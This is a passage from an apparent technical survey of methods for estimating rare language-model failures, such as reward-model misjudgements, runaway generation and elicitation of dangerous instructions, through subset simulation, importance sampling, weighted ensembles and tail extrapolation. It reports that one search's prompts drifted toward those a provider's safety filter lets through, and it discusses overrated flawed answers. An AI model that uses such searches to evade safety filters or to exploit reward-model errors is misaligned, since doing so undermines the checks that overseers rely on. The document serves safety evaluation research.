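where ρ(i) is the correlation, i steps apart, in whether a state passes the next threshold. A chain that forgets its past at every step has γ = 0, and one that never moves has γ = 9.

For a probability of one in a million, six levels of 1,000 samples cost 5,500 evaluations, because each level after the first reuses 100 survivors. The relative error is 23% if the chains mix perfectly and 46% if γ is 3. Plain counting would need 18.5 million samples to match the former and 4.6 million to match the latter. For a relative error of 10%, the costs are:

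| True failure rate | Evaluations if γ = 0 | Evaluations if γ = 3 | Plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,400 | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 30,000 | 120,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 66,000 | 270,000 | 100 billion |

The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, so at the bottom of the table a thousandfold drop in probability only about doubles it. At a failure probability of one in 100, slow chains make the method worse than counting. The choice of 10% for p₀ matters little. Zuev and colleagues show that values from 0.1 to 0.3 are about equally efficient, and by their formula the error stays within about 5% of the best possible.

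The formula assumes that samples from different chains are uncorrelated, which Zuev and colleagues admit may not hold. The assumption matters most when the chains barely move. If no chain accepted a step, γ would be 9 and the formula would give an error of 73%. But the second batch would consist of ten copies each of 100 responses. The next selection would leave ten different responses and the one after that would leave only one, so the run could not measure anything rarer than one in 1,000.

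The formula also leaves out correlations between levels. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, gives the full expression, which has a term for each pair of levels. If the errors at all six levels rose and fell together, the 23% would become 57%. Breitung also ran a textbook example 500 times and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal. It is therefore better to report the uncertainty as a multiplicative factor than as a symmetric margin. With a relative error of 46%, about 95% of estimates fall within a factor of 2.5 of the median.

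Adaptive multilevel splitting, a closely related method, discards every sample below the threshold, copies randomly chosen survivors to restore the number of samples, and then moves the copies with a Markov chain (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied it to image classifiers. There it estimates the probability that a random disturbance of an image changes the classifier's answer (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). The method suits image classifiers well because the correct class's lead over its closest rival is a natural level function that reaches zero exactly where the answer changes, and because a small change to an image usually changes that lead only slightly. Text has neither advantage by default, though some researchers apply splitting to a language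 model's internal activations instead.

### Markov chains over whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the cut-and-rewrite step on text, but with gradually stronger tilts in place of hard thresholds. They choose a number φ(y) that they can compute for any finished text y, tilt the model's distribution by exp(−λφ(y)) for several values of λ, and pool the samples with the averaged weights described earlier. A text's weight is then

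1 / Σ αⱼ exp(−λⱼφ(y))/Z(λⱼ),

where αⱼ is the share of tilt j in the mixture and Z(λⱼ) is its normalising constant. The model's own probability of the text cancels. The constants Z are unknown, but each is itself an average that the pooled samples can estimate, which yields a set of equations to solve together. The tilts need to overlap, much as successive levels do, because the overlaps determine the ratios between the constants.

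Their test model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories. Dorman and colleagues asked how often it writes something very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index, and how often it writes a text with an unusually high or low probability. The readability index takes little computation. When the quantity of interest takes a lot, they suggest tilting towards a correlated quantity that takes less. For a reward model, that would mean guiding the chains with a stand-in for the reference judge and using the judge itself only on the final samples.

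Yang and colleagues point out that the reference values in this work came from ordinary sampling, so the estimates of the smallest probabilities are unconfirmed. In their test, described earlier, the sampler never produced any of the three events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to local changes, which have trouble reaching isolated groups of texts. Rewriting a text from a point near its end changes very little, while rewriting from near the start produces an almost fresh sample, which will seldom be as extreme as the text it replaces. Subset simulation with the same steps would probably have the same difficulty, although nobody seems to have tried it on those events.

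### RARETRAP

Eshra and colleagues' RARETRAP framework runs subset simulation on the 200 normally distributed random numbers that generate each prompt, rather than on the text itself, because small steps are easy to define for numbers. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, a fixed rotation mixes the 200 numbers. A linear map then turns the result into a point in the embedding space of a small language model, the surrogate, where each token is also a point. The framework adjusts the spread of the possible points to match that of the surrogate's tokens, then picks the token nearest to the mapped point. The target model responds to the resulting text, and the severity of its response serves as the level.

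They studied two kinds of severe response. In over-generation, the response runs to at least 20,000 tokens. In degenerate repetition, a score that depends on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences reaches 0.99 out of 1. The ten open-weight target models always chose their most likely next token, so chance entered only through the prompt. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sampled as usual. These are some of the results for over-generation, all with the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B:

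| Target model | Estimated probability | Responses generated | Intermediate thresholds (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1 | 200 | none |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1 in 76 | 1,900 | 3,706 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1 in 108 | 2,800 | 637; 1,267 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 in 254 | 2,800 | 330; 562 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 1 in 3,000 | 3,700 | 878; 1,719; 8,118 |

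The estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract are plain counts. RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 cause the behaviour, which happened in 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models. It uses levels only for the rarer cases. For Claude's rate of one in 3,000, the error formula gives 17% with perfect mixing and 34% with γ = 3. Plain counting would need about 100,000 responses to match the first figure and about 26,000 to match the second. Levels therefore reduce the number of responses needed by a factor of between 7 and 28, and the reduction would be larger for rarer events.

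The samples at each level also show how the behaviour comes about. Nearly every GPT-5.4 response that hit the limit had used its whole budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. With Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but only about 30% of those at the fourth level, because the chains had moved towards prompts that the filter allows.

To check the estimates, Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times on each of four configurations. In all four, the average fell within the 95% interval from plain counting. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. They also repeated some runs with higher token limits. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated probability was 0.76% for reaching 32,768 tokens and 0.39% for reaching 20,000. For Nemotron, it was 1.5% for 100,000 tokens and 0.93% for 20,000. Since any response that reaches the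 higher limit also passes the lower one, the true probability can't be higher for the higher limit. Either the sampling error in single runs approaches a factor of two, or a new random draw of the conversion rule changed the prompts.

The choice of surrogate matters much more. When Nemotron supplied the embedding space for its own prompts, its estimate rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these probabilities as rates in deployment because of differences this large.

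### Splitting and merging partial responses

Weighted ensemble sampling intervenes while the policy is still generating a response, so it doesn't need Markov chains. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from physics simulations. It starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N, and the policy extends them to a checkpoint. The method then sorts these openings into bins according to how promising they look. From each occupied bin it draws about the same number of openings, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies drawn. The policy extends the copies to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats until the responses are finished. The estimate of the failure probability is the total weight of the finished responses that fail.

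In the running example, suppose that one answer in 100 opens by multiplying all the primes together, and that one in 100 of those ends as a flawed proof that the reward model overrates. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. Of 1,000 openings, about ten are of this type. Weighted ensemble turns them into 500 copies with a combined weight of 0.01, and about five of the copies end in failure. The relative error is 56%, compared with 316% for 1,000 ordinary responses. Plain counting would need about 32,000 responses to reach 56%.

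Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however one chooses the bins. Let v be the probability that an opening ends in failure if the model completes it. Extending the opening leaves v unchanged on average, because the model writes the extension in its usual way. Now take a bin with total weight W, whose openings have weights wᵢ and failure probabilities vᵢ. Their expected contribution to the estimate is Σ wᵢvᵢ. After resampling, the bin holds n copies of weight W/n, and each is a copy of opening i with probability wᵢ/W. The expected contribution is now

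n × (W/n) × Σ (wᵢ/W) vᵢ = Σ wᵢvᵢ,

the same as before. The number of copies and the grouping both cancel.

Bad bins still make the estimate imprecise. If the flawed proofs in the example began like any other answer, they would sit in the large bin, which shrinks from about 990 openings to 500, and the variance would nearly double compared with plain counting. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that each bin contributes in proportion to

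(π²/α) × (U + V),

where π is the bin's probability under the model, α is its share of the N places, U is the uncertainty that the next stretch of text adds, and V is the variance of the failure probabilities within the bin. Good bins therefore collect openings with similar prospects. They also protect variety, since every occupied bin keeps at least one opening. The simple two-token look-ahead that Yang and colleagues tested had no such protection and ended up with copies of a few openings.

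Liu and colleagues sort openings by a running score or by the language model's internal representations. This requires no training, whereas Zhao and colleagues' method requires training to learn its predictions. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on several safety tasks, including toxic stories, with both small and large models. Four of the five have also worked on a multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

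Sorting the openings requires no verdicts, so a study of a reward model would need the reference judge only for the finished responses. The same responses give an unbiased estimate for any other definition of failure, so an investigator could change the margin or the threshold afterwards without sampling again. The new estimate may be noisy if the bins suited only the old definition.

### Finding a level function for a reward model's errors

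All these methods need a level function, a number that rises as failure approaches. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model as a possible source of this number, with "score above a threshold" as the rare event. The score is an ideal level function for that event because it defines the event exactly, takes little compute, and is available for every finished response. But it can't serve as a level function for errors of the reward model itself, since a high score may be correct.

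Yang and colleagues explain that when the event is a plain yes or no, a level function must give informative values to responses that do not fail and, for methods that act while a response is being written, to partial responses. The ideal function is the probability that a response will end in failure, but it is unavailable because computing it exactly would already reveal the failure rate, and learning it takes examples of failures.

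An investigator can get around this by reversing the order of the conditions when answers can be checked automatically. Suppose the policy gets 20% of mathematics problems with known numerical answers wrong. Wrong answers are then common and easy to check. Among them, the reward score is again a proper level function, because every wrong answer above the threshold is an overrated bad answer. If one wrong answer in 200,000 scores that high, the overall rate is one in a million, and five or six levels would reach it. The chains would reject any rewrite that was correct. Nobody has published such an experiment, but it needs only existing tools. The experiment would miss answers that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

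Without an automatic check, the levels have to come from the judge's scores. In an earlier example, one response in 100 scored above the reward threshold and one in 10,000 of those was bad, so a 10% error required a million verdicts. Subset simulation could cover the first factor of 100 with levels on the reward score, which need no verdicts, and the remaining factor of 10,000 with four levels of decreasing judge score. By the error formula, those four levels would take about 20,000 verdicts with perfect mixing and 80,000 with γ = 3.

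That saving exists only if the judge's scores decline gradually. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 to almost every response above the threshold and 0.1 to the rare bad one. The lowest tenth of a batch would then differ from the rest only by noise in the judge's scores, so selecting it would not bring the chains closer to a bad answer. Many errors are probably like this. The flawed proof about primes fails because of a single false claim, and no version of the proof has a slightly less false claim.

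Ties cause a similar problem. If a generative reward model grades from 1 to 10 and 40% of a batch scores 9, no threshold separates the best tenth. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates. In one Qwen3-14B run with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and their table gives no probability for that run. To avoid most exact ties with a generative reward model, the investigator could average the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities.

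### When the levels lead the wrong way

A level function can also rise steadily and lead to the wrong failures. The best studied of several examples constructed by Breitung has two independent standard normal variables, u₁ and u₂. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 4, with a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, or if u₂ exceeds 5, which is 110 times less likely. Each variable has a safety margin that reaches zero at failure, and the level depends on the smaller margin. As the variables increase, the margin for u₁ shrinks slowly up to 3.5 and quickly after that, while the margin for u₂ shrinks quickly up to 2 and slowly after that.

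Early on, a high u₂ therefore looks more dangerous than a high u₁. With 10% levels, passing the second threshold takes a u₂ above about 2.3 or a u₁ above about 3.7. In a batch of 1,000, an average of about one sample passes because of u₁, and many batches contain none. The chains then move towards u₂ = 5 and miss the high-u₁ failures, which make up 99% of the total.

Kanjilal and Bect repeated this example 10,000 times in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026). With 1,000 samples per level, the average estimate was almost exactly right, at 3.21 in 100,000. But single runs were typically wrong by a factor of about 36, and still by a factor of five with 4,000 samples per level. A run that settles on u₂ gives an estimate of about 3 in 10 million and no sign that this is wrong. If the chains mix well, the error formula gives a relative error of about 25%.

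In another of Breitung's examples, two level functions describe exactly the same set of failures, but the first gives the right estimate and the second gives one 110 times too low, because the second is nearly flat until just before the likelier failure. With the second function as printed, the early levels would lead toward the likelier failure, but multiplying the function by about 20 produces the error Breitung describes. In a further example, four equally likely failure regions lie in different directions, and only nine of 50 runs found all four. Breitung fears that missing a region lowers the estimate. Since the four regions are mirror images, the conditional probabilities are the same in each, and losing one need not change the estimate. The run would still miss a quarter of the failures, which matters to anyone who wants to inspect them.

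A reward model could easily have this kind of landscape. Suppose a bad answer can score above 0.8 in two ways. Padding an empty answer with confident detail raises the score gradually, from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, but passes 0.8 only once in 100 million responses. A flawed proof passes 0.8 once in a million. Similar answers, such as a proof that breaks off or contains an obvious slip, score only 0.4, so the score jumps once the proof is complete and has no obvious slip. Thresholds at 0.6 and 0.7 would select padded answers and discard the unfinished proofs. Rewriting the second half of a padded answer about travel never turns it into a proof, so most runs would miss the flawed proofs and give an estimate near one in 100 million, a hundred times too low.

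To address this, Kanjilal and Bect divide the space into bins by direction and give each bin its own thresholds, so each sample is compared only with others in the same bin. The typical error fell from a factor of 36 to a factor of two, with 13% more evaluations, when they used 1,000 samples per level and bins that separated the two kinds of failure. The error hardly changed when they used 500 samples per level and bins that did not separate them. In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) propose another modification for chains that fail to explore the whole space.

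For a reward model, the natural bins are topics or types of request. The investigator would then rank proofs only against other proofs, and an unfinished one scoring 0.4 might be in the top tenth. The investigator would multiply each bin's estimate by its share of the traffic and add the results. This requires guessing in advance which inputs fail in different ways, and one weakness could still hide an unrelated one within the same topic.

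## What high dimension does to each method

Engineers call a reliability problem high-dimensional when it has many uncertain inputs. A simulated earthquake may need a separate random number for every time step, and Zuev notes that problems with about 1,000 inputs are not unusual. A 400-token response is high-dimensional too, but text adds two difficulties unrelated to the number of inputs. Tokens are discrete, so a method can't move a response slightly closer to failure the way it can raise a ground acceleration by 1%. Failure can also depend on how distant parts of the text fit together. In the flawed proof about primes, changing "add 1" to "subtract 1" and "remainder 1" to "remainder 3" produces the valid textbook proof, but only if the prompt asked about primes that leave remainder 3.

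The most direct calculation divides the range of each of d inputs into n intervals and checks every combination. This takes n^d evaluations, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for ten intervals and 1,000 inputs, so it is impractical with many inputs. The number of evaluations that plain counting needs does not grow this way.

### FORM, SORM and the design point

The first-order and second-order reliability methods, FORM and SORM, estimate a failure probability without random sampling. Researchers completed the theory in the 1980s, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) describes the two methods as perhaps still the most important results behind modern engineering design codes. Both follow the same steps:

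1. Transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the failing point closest to the origin. This is the design point, and it is also the most likely failing input, because the probability density falls with distance from the origin. The search usually needs the gradient of the level function.
3. Replace the boundary of the failure region with a simple surface that touches it at the design point, and calculate the probability beyond that surface.

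FORM uses a flat surface. If the design point is at distance β from the origin, the estimate is Φ(−β), the probability that a single standard normal variable falls below −β. A distance of 4.75 gives one in a million. SORM also uses the curvature κᵢ of the boundary in each of the other d − 1 directions, and its usual formula is

p ≈ Φ(−β) × Π (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2),

where κᵢ is positive if the boundary bends away from the origin.

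Suppose β is 4.75 and the boundary bends away with a curvature of only 0.01 in every direction, like the surface of a ball with a radius of 100. The estimates then compare with the true probability as follows:

| Number of variables | FORM | SORM | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻²² |

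With 1,000 variables, SORM's estimate is 100,000 times too high and FORM's is 10¹⁵ times too high. Both methods approximate the boundary near the design point, but almost no samples fall there. A random sample's distance from the origin is close to √d, which is 31.6 for 1,000 variables, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. That far out, this boundary has typically moved from 4.75 to about 9.7. The density at the design point is about 10²¹² times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the design point has so little volume that it contributes almost nothing to the failure probability.

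Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used this kind of geometry to challenge the importance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. They called the thin shell that holds nearly all the probability the "Important Ring". Chiron (2023) notes that design points generally lie outside it. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) points out, however, that in a few dimensions the region around the design point often contributes much of the failure probability.

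These methods can still be accurate with many variables. FORM is exact for a flat boundary in any dimension. If the boundary in the example curved in only nine directions, the answer for 1,000 variables would be the same as for ten. *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations* (2025) disputes the common view that SORM is hopeless in high dimensions, and shows how to compute its correction for random processes however small the time steps. But a user may not know whether their problem is one of these favorable cases. According to *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but provides no measure of its own accuracy.

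Neither method applies directly to text, because a set of token sequences has no smooth boundary with a slope or a curvature. Even if an investigator could find the most likely failing response, it might be a poor guide to other failing responses. Suppose a response has 400 tokens, and at each one the natural choice has a probability of 90%. The most likely response contains only natural choices and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, while an ordinary response differs from it at about 40 tokens. Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show a similar gap. The model's most likely answer was harmful for far fewer questions than its sampled answers were.

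### How the sample size depends on mismatch

Importance sampling requires a proposal distribution but not a boundary. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that it needs roughly exp(KL(P_E‖Q)) samples, where P_E is the reference distribution conditioned on failure and Q is the proposal. The number of dimensions does not appear in this expression.

Plain counting, whose proposal is the reference distribution P, provides a check on the rule. Every failure z has P_E(z) = P(z)/p, so the logarithm of P_E(z)/P(z) is always log(1/p). The divergence is therefore log(1/p), and the rule gives 1/p samples. For a one-in-a-million failure, the divergence is 13.8 nats and the rule gives a million samples, enough to expect one failure.

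The theorem also shows that with e^t times this many samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4), plus a term that depends on how much the log weights vary. With e^t times fewer samples than this number, the probability that the estimate reaches even half the true value is at most e^(−t/2), again plus a term for the variation. Chatterjee and Diaconis didn't try to make these bounds tight. For plain counting, where the log weights don't vary, the first bound requires 10,000/p samples to bring the error down to 10%, although 100/p are enough. The rule shows roughly how many samples make estimation possible, but not how precise the estimate will be.

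Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for an estimate to converge as failures become rarer or the dimension grows. The number of samples must be far larger than the ratio P_E(z)/Q(z) for nearly all real failures z. This condition gives a better warning than the KL rule, which suggested only 22 samples for the uneven proposal in the ten-answer example. The most common answer makes up 40% of the real failures but 0.01% of that proposal's draws, a ratio of 4,000, so a reliable estimate needs far more than 4,000 samples, however often the proposal produces the other nine answers.

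### When a normal proposal works

Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied when importance sampling works with many standard normal inputs. They found that it works with proposals centred on the design points if each proposal's covariance matrix stays close to the identity matrix, which means that each variable keeps roughly its original spread and remains nearly uncorrelated with the others.

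A flat boundary at distance 4.75 shows why. Moving the centre of the proposal to the design point changes the distribution in one direction and leaves it exactly right in all the others. The divergence is 1.6 nats and a 10% relative error takes about 540 samples, whether there are ten variables or 1,000. But if the proposal is also 20% too wide in every direction, each variable adds about 0.03 nats to the divergence. Ten variables add 0.3 nats in total, which hardly matters, while 1,000 add about 30 nats and multiply the required sample size by roughly 7 trillion.

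Au and Beck also concluded that proposals built from a preliminary batch of random samples generally don't work in high dimensions. One reason is that random variation in the other directions hides the direction of failure. Averaging ten failing samples from the flat-boundary example typically gives a direction about 11 degrees off the true one with ten variables, but 64 degrees off with 1,000. A proposal centred 4.75 units away in the direction that is 64 degrees off has a divergence of 14.7 nats, worse than the 13.8 nats of plain counting.

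Beh and colleagues confirm that the direction of the proposal matters a great deal. For a flat boundary, the KL divergence of the best normal proposal approaches 0.42 nats as failures become rarer, in any number of dimensions. If the direction stays wrong, the divergence grows without limit. They also found that the best proposal is so narrow that its estimates have infinite variance. The divergence can stay small in such cases because it averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that this reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain counting may converge faster than the best proposal once there are enough samples for both methods to work.

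Some engineering problems have enough structure to avoid these difficulties. For a linear system under normally distributed forces, Beck and Zuev describe a method that uses the known condition for failure at each time step. Its relative error with N samples is about 1/√N, however rare the failure. But for general nonlinear problems in high dimensions, Katafygiotis and Zuev concluded that choosing a suitable fixed proposal is practically impossible. Reward model errors are probably closer to the general nonlinear case, since nobody has a formula for the responses that a reward model misjudges.

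### The length of a text

For text, the KL divergence is a sum over tokens. At each position, one compares the proposal's next-token probabilities with those of the policy conditioned on eventual failure, then averages over the failing texts. A mismatch of 0.05 nats at one position is about the same as using a coin that lands heads 35% of the time in place of a fair one. Over 400 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, which requires about 500 million samples. The table gives the sample size from the KL rule for other lengths:

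| Mismatch per token | 50 tokens | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 1 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 0.01 nats | 1.6 | 55 | 500 million |
| 0.05 nats | 12 | 500 million | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A proposal with too much mismatch is worse than plain counting. For a one-in-a-million failure, plain counting has a total divergence of 13.8 nats, regardless of text length. To improve on it, a proposal's divergence must average less than 0.035 nats per token over 400 tokens, or 0.007 over 2,000. The rare-token tests by Yang and colleagues used texts of 10 and 50 tokens, so their large savings may not carry over to answers of ordinary length.

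However, long texts are a problem only if the mismatch continues throughout. Once a response is certain to fail, conditioning on failure no longer changes the next-token probabilities, so switching back to the policy at that point, as described earlier, adds no further mismatch.

Dependence between distant tokens can also cause mismatch. Suppose a response contains six random digits, followed later by six more, and it fails only if the second six repeat the first in order. If all digits are equally likely, the failure rate is one in a million. A proposal that sets the probabilities at each position separately, as ITGIS does, does best by leaving every digit equally likely, which gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, the same as plain counting. A proposal that writes from left to right and copies the earlier digits has a divergence of zero. Both proposals cover the same 12 digits, so the number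 of coordinates can't explain the difference.

The rule that makes a proof invalid is not as simple as copying digits. Yang and colleagues describe the general task as a coordinated change to the next-token probabilities after every possible opening. An effective proposal for flawed proofs would have to make "add 1" more likely after some arguments but not others.

### Markov chains in many dimensions

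The Markov chains in subset simulation have a similar problem, even though the method uses no importance weights. The ordinary Metropolis algorithm changes every variable at once and then accepts or rejects the whole step. If it adds standard normal noise to 1,000 variables, the density at the proposed point is typically lower than at the current point by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, so the chain almost never moves. Much smaller steps avoid rejection, but the chain then takes a long time to move far.

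The version that engineers use decides separately whether to change each variable, then checks once whether the new point is above the threshold. With the same amount of noise, it changes about 70% of the variables in each step before that check. Zuev and colleagues explain that this requires the variables to be independent before conditioning on failure. Tokens are not independent, since changing one word affects which words are likely to follow. The cut-and-rewrite step described earlier solves this problem because the policy writes the new ending, so a longer text does not in itself make rejection more likely. However, it does not provide small steps, because even one changed token can lead to a completely different ending.

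### Ways round the difficulties

A steered or retrained language model can serve as the proposal, and it can learn dependencies between distant parts of a text. The difficulties are finding a signal to guide the search and handling the mismatch that accumulates over long responses.

RARETRAP maps 200 normal variables to a prompt, which allows small steps, although the text still jumps when the nearest token changes. The drawback is that this mapping changes the reference distribution.

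Methods that resample during generation, such as weighted ensemble, have no likelihood ratios to multiply, so mismatch can't build up with length. Engineers use a close equivalent called splitting, which treats a simulated earthquake as a path through time and gives promising paths several continuations. Beck and Zuev point out that splitting can't handle uncertainty about the structure itself, because each new path must keep the parameters of the path it came from. Prompts play a similar role to those parameters for a reward model, so resampling can explore many continuations of an answer but can't reach a rare prompt that was missing from the initial sample.

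An investigator can also fit a distribution to a model's internal activations, which are continuous even though tokens are not, and calculate the probability of failure from the fit. The estimate then depends on whether the fitted distribution is accurate in a region where there may be no data.

The table summarises how each method handles the three difficulties. E marks entries based on experiments, and A marks entries based on argument or proof. None of the experiments measured a reward model's misjudgements, so applying any of these results to such misjudgements is an inference.

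| Method | Many coordinates | No small steps | Meaning across the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | No effect (A) | No effect (A) | No effect (A) |
| FORM and SORM | Can fail badly if the boundary curves in many directions (A) | Not applicable to text (A) | Not applicable to text (A) |
| Importance sampling with a normal proposal | Needs the right direction and spread (A) | Needs a continuous map to text (A) | Depends on the map (A) |
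| Importance sampling with independent tokens (ITGIS) | Mismatch adds up (A) | Worked on small transformers (E) | No gain if distant tokens must match (A) |
| Importance sampling with a language model | Large savings at 50 tokens (E), but mismatch can add up (A) | Small steps not needed (E) | 10 to 20 times fewer samples for harmful answers (E) |
| Markov chains with cut-and-rewrite steps | Length alone does not cause rejection (A) | Found no events rarer than 1 in 100,000 in one test (E) | Need a score that rises gradually (A) |
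| RARETRAP | Agreed with counting using 200 variables (E) | Small steps in the random numbers (E) | Untested, as the events were length and repetition |
| Weighted ensemble | No likelihood ratios to multiply (A) | Small steps not needed (A) | More efficient than counting for toxic stories (E) |
| Fitting activations | Better than a constant guess on small transformers (E) | Activations are continuous (A) | Depends on what the activations represent (A) |

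## Estimating a probability without observing the failure

Extrapolation can estimate how common failures are without observing any, whereas importance sampling and splitting have to reach some first. The investigator measures something more common, such as how close ordinary responses come to failing, fits a formula to the measurements and extends it to the rare event. No data cover the extended range, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the formula still holds there.

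### Fitting a curve to the tail

Hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from much shorter records, often with a method called peaks over threshold. They keep only the observations above a high threshold and fit a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which those observations exceed it. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For most standard continuous distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution,

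P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and ξ is the quantity 1/c that the Hill estimator measures. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at an excess of σ/|ξ| and nothing larger can occur.

Small differences in shape have large effects far out. Suppose a reference judge scores 10,000 of a policy's responses on the same open-ended scale as the reward model, and a misjudgement is a response that the reward model scores more than 20 points above the judge. The largest gap in the sample is about 11. The investigator sets the threshold at 6.2, which 100 of the gaps exceed, and considers three curves for the excesses:

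| | ξ = −0.1, σ = 1.1 | ξ = 0, σ = 1 | ξ = 0.1, σ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gaps above 7.2 | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| Expected gaps above 8.2 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Expected gaps above 9.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected gaps above 10.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Probability of a gap above 20 | 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

Chance moves the first count by about 5 in either direction, so we can't tell these curves apart from this sample. If one of the last two is correct, its likelihood given 100 excesses is typically higher than the other's by a factor of less than two. Yet their failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred, and failure is impossible under the first curve. If the best fit is ξ = 0, the usual 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which corresponds to failure rates from zero to about six in a million. Telling the last two curves apart fairly reliably would take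 about 1,000 excesses, or 100,000 verdicts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even if a language model never fails in a test, its probability of failing can vary measurably from prompt to prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability p that a sampled response shows the behaviour in question. They aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts after testing only 1,000.

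Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is often close to a straight-line function of ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent halves from −6 to −3, and if the line holds, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The forecast is therefore 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, for the top prompt in 10,000, and 10^(−0.75), or about 18%, for the top prompt in 100,000.

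To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts designed to elicit instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with a separate set of 100,000 for each substance. In most experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, which can be computed in a single run of the model. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, though 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

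They also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The normal fit missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, and 72% of its forecasts were too low, compared with 34% for the line. Both fits are reasonable, and they needed the larger set of prompts to find out which was better.

This approach would suit estimating how often a reward model misranks a pair of responses. When the model ranks a pair correctly, the better response's lead in score shows how close the pair was to being misranked. An investigator could take 10,000 pairs easy enough that the model ranks them all correctly, fit a curve to the smallest leads, and extend it to a lead of zero. Each pair needs only one verdict on which response is better, and every verdict contributes information even though no pair is misranked.

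In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe three causes of error in such forecasts. Chance variation in the top scores makes the forecast somewhat too high on average with the usual fitting procedure. A tail that curves instead of following a straight line can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test makes it too low, because a curve fitted to the other inputs can't reflect it. If flawed proofs of the kind described earlier come up once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of containing one, while a million prompts in deployment contain about ten.

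Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, on real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. One of the larger errors was 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that stands in for the test and a large part that stands in for deployment. They compute the forecast from the small part, compare it with the highest scores in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They use only adjustments that lower an input's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more dangerous to match a high forecast. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, the squared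 forecast error on new inputs fell by a factor of about 60 (about 8 without squaring), compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3 (about 1.8 without squaring).

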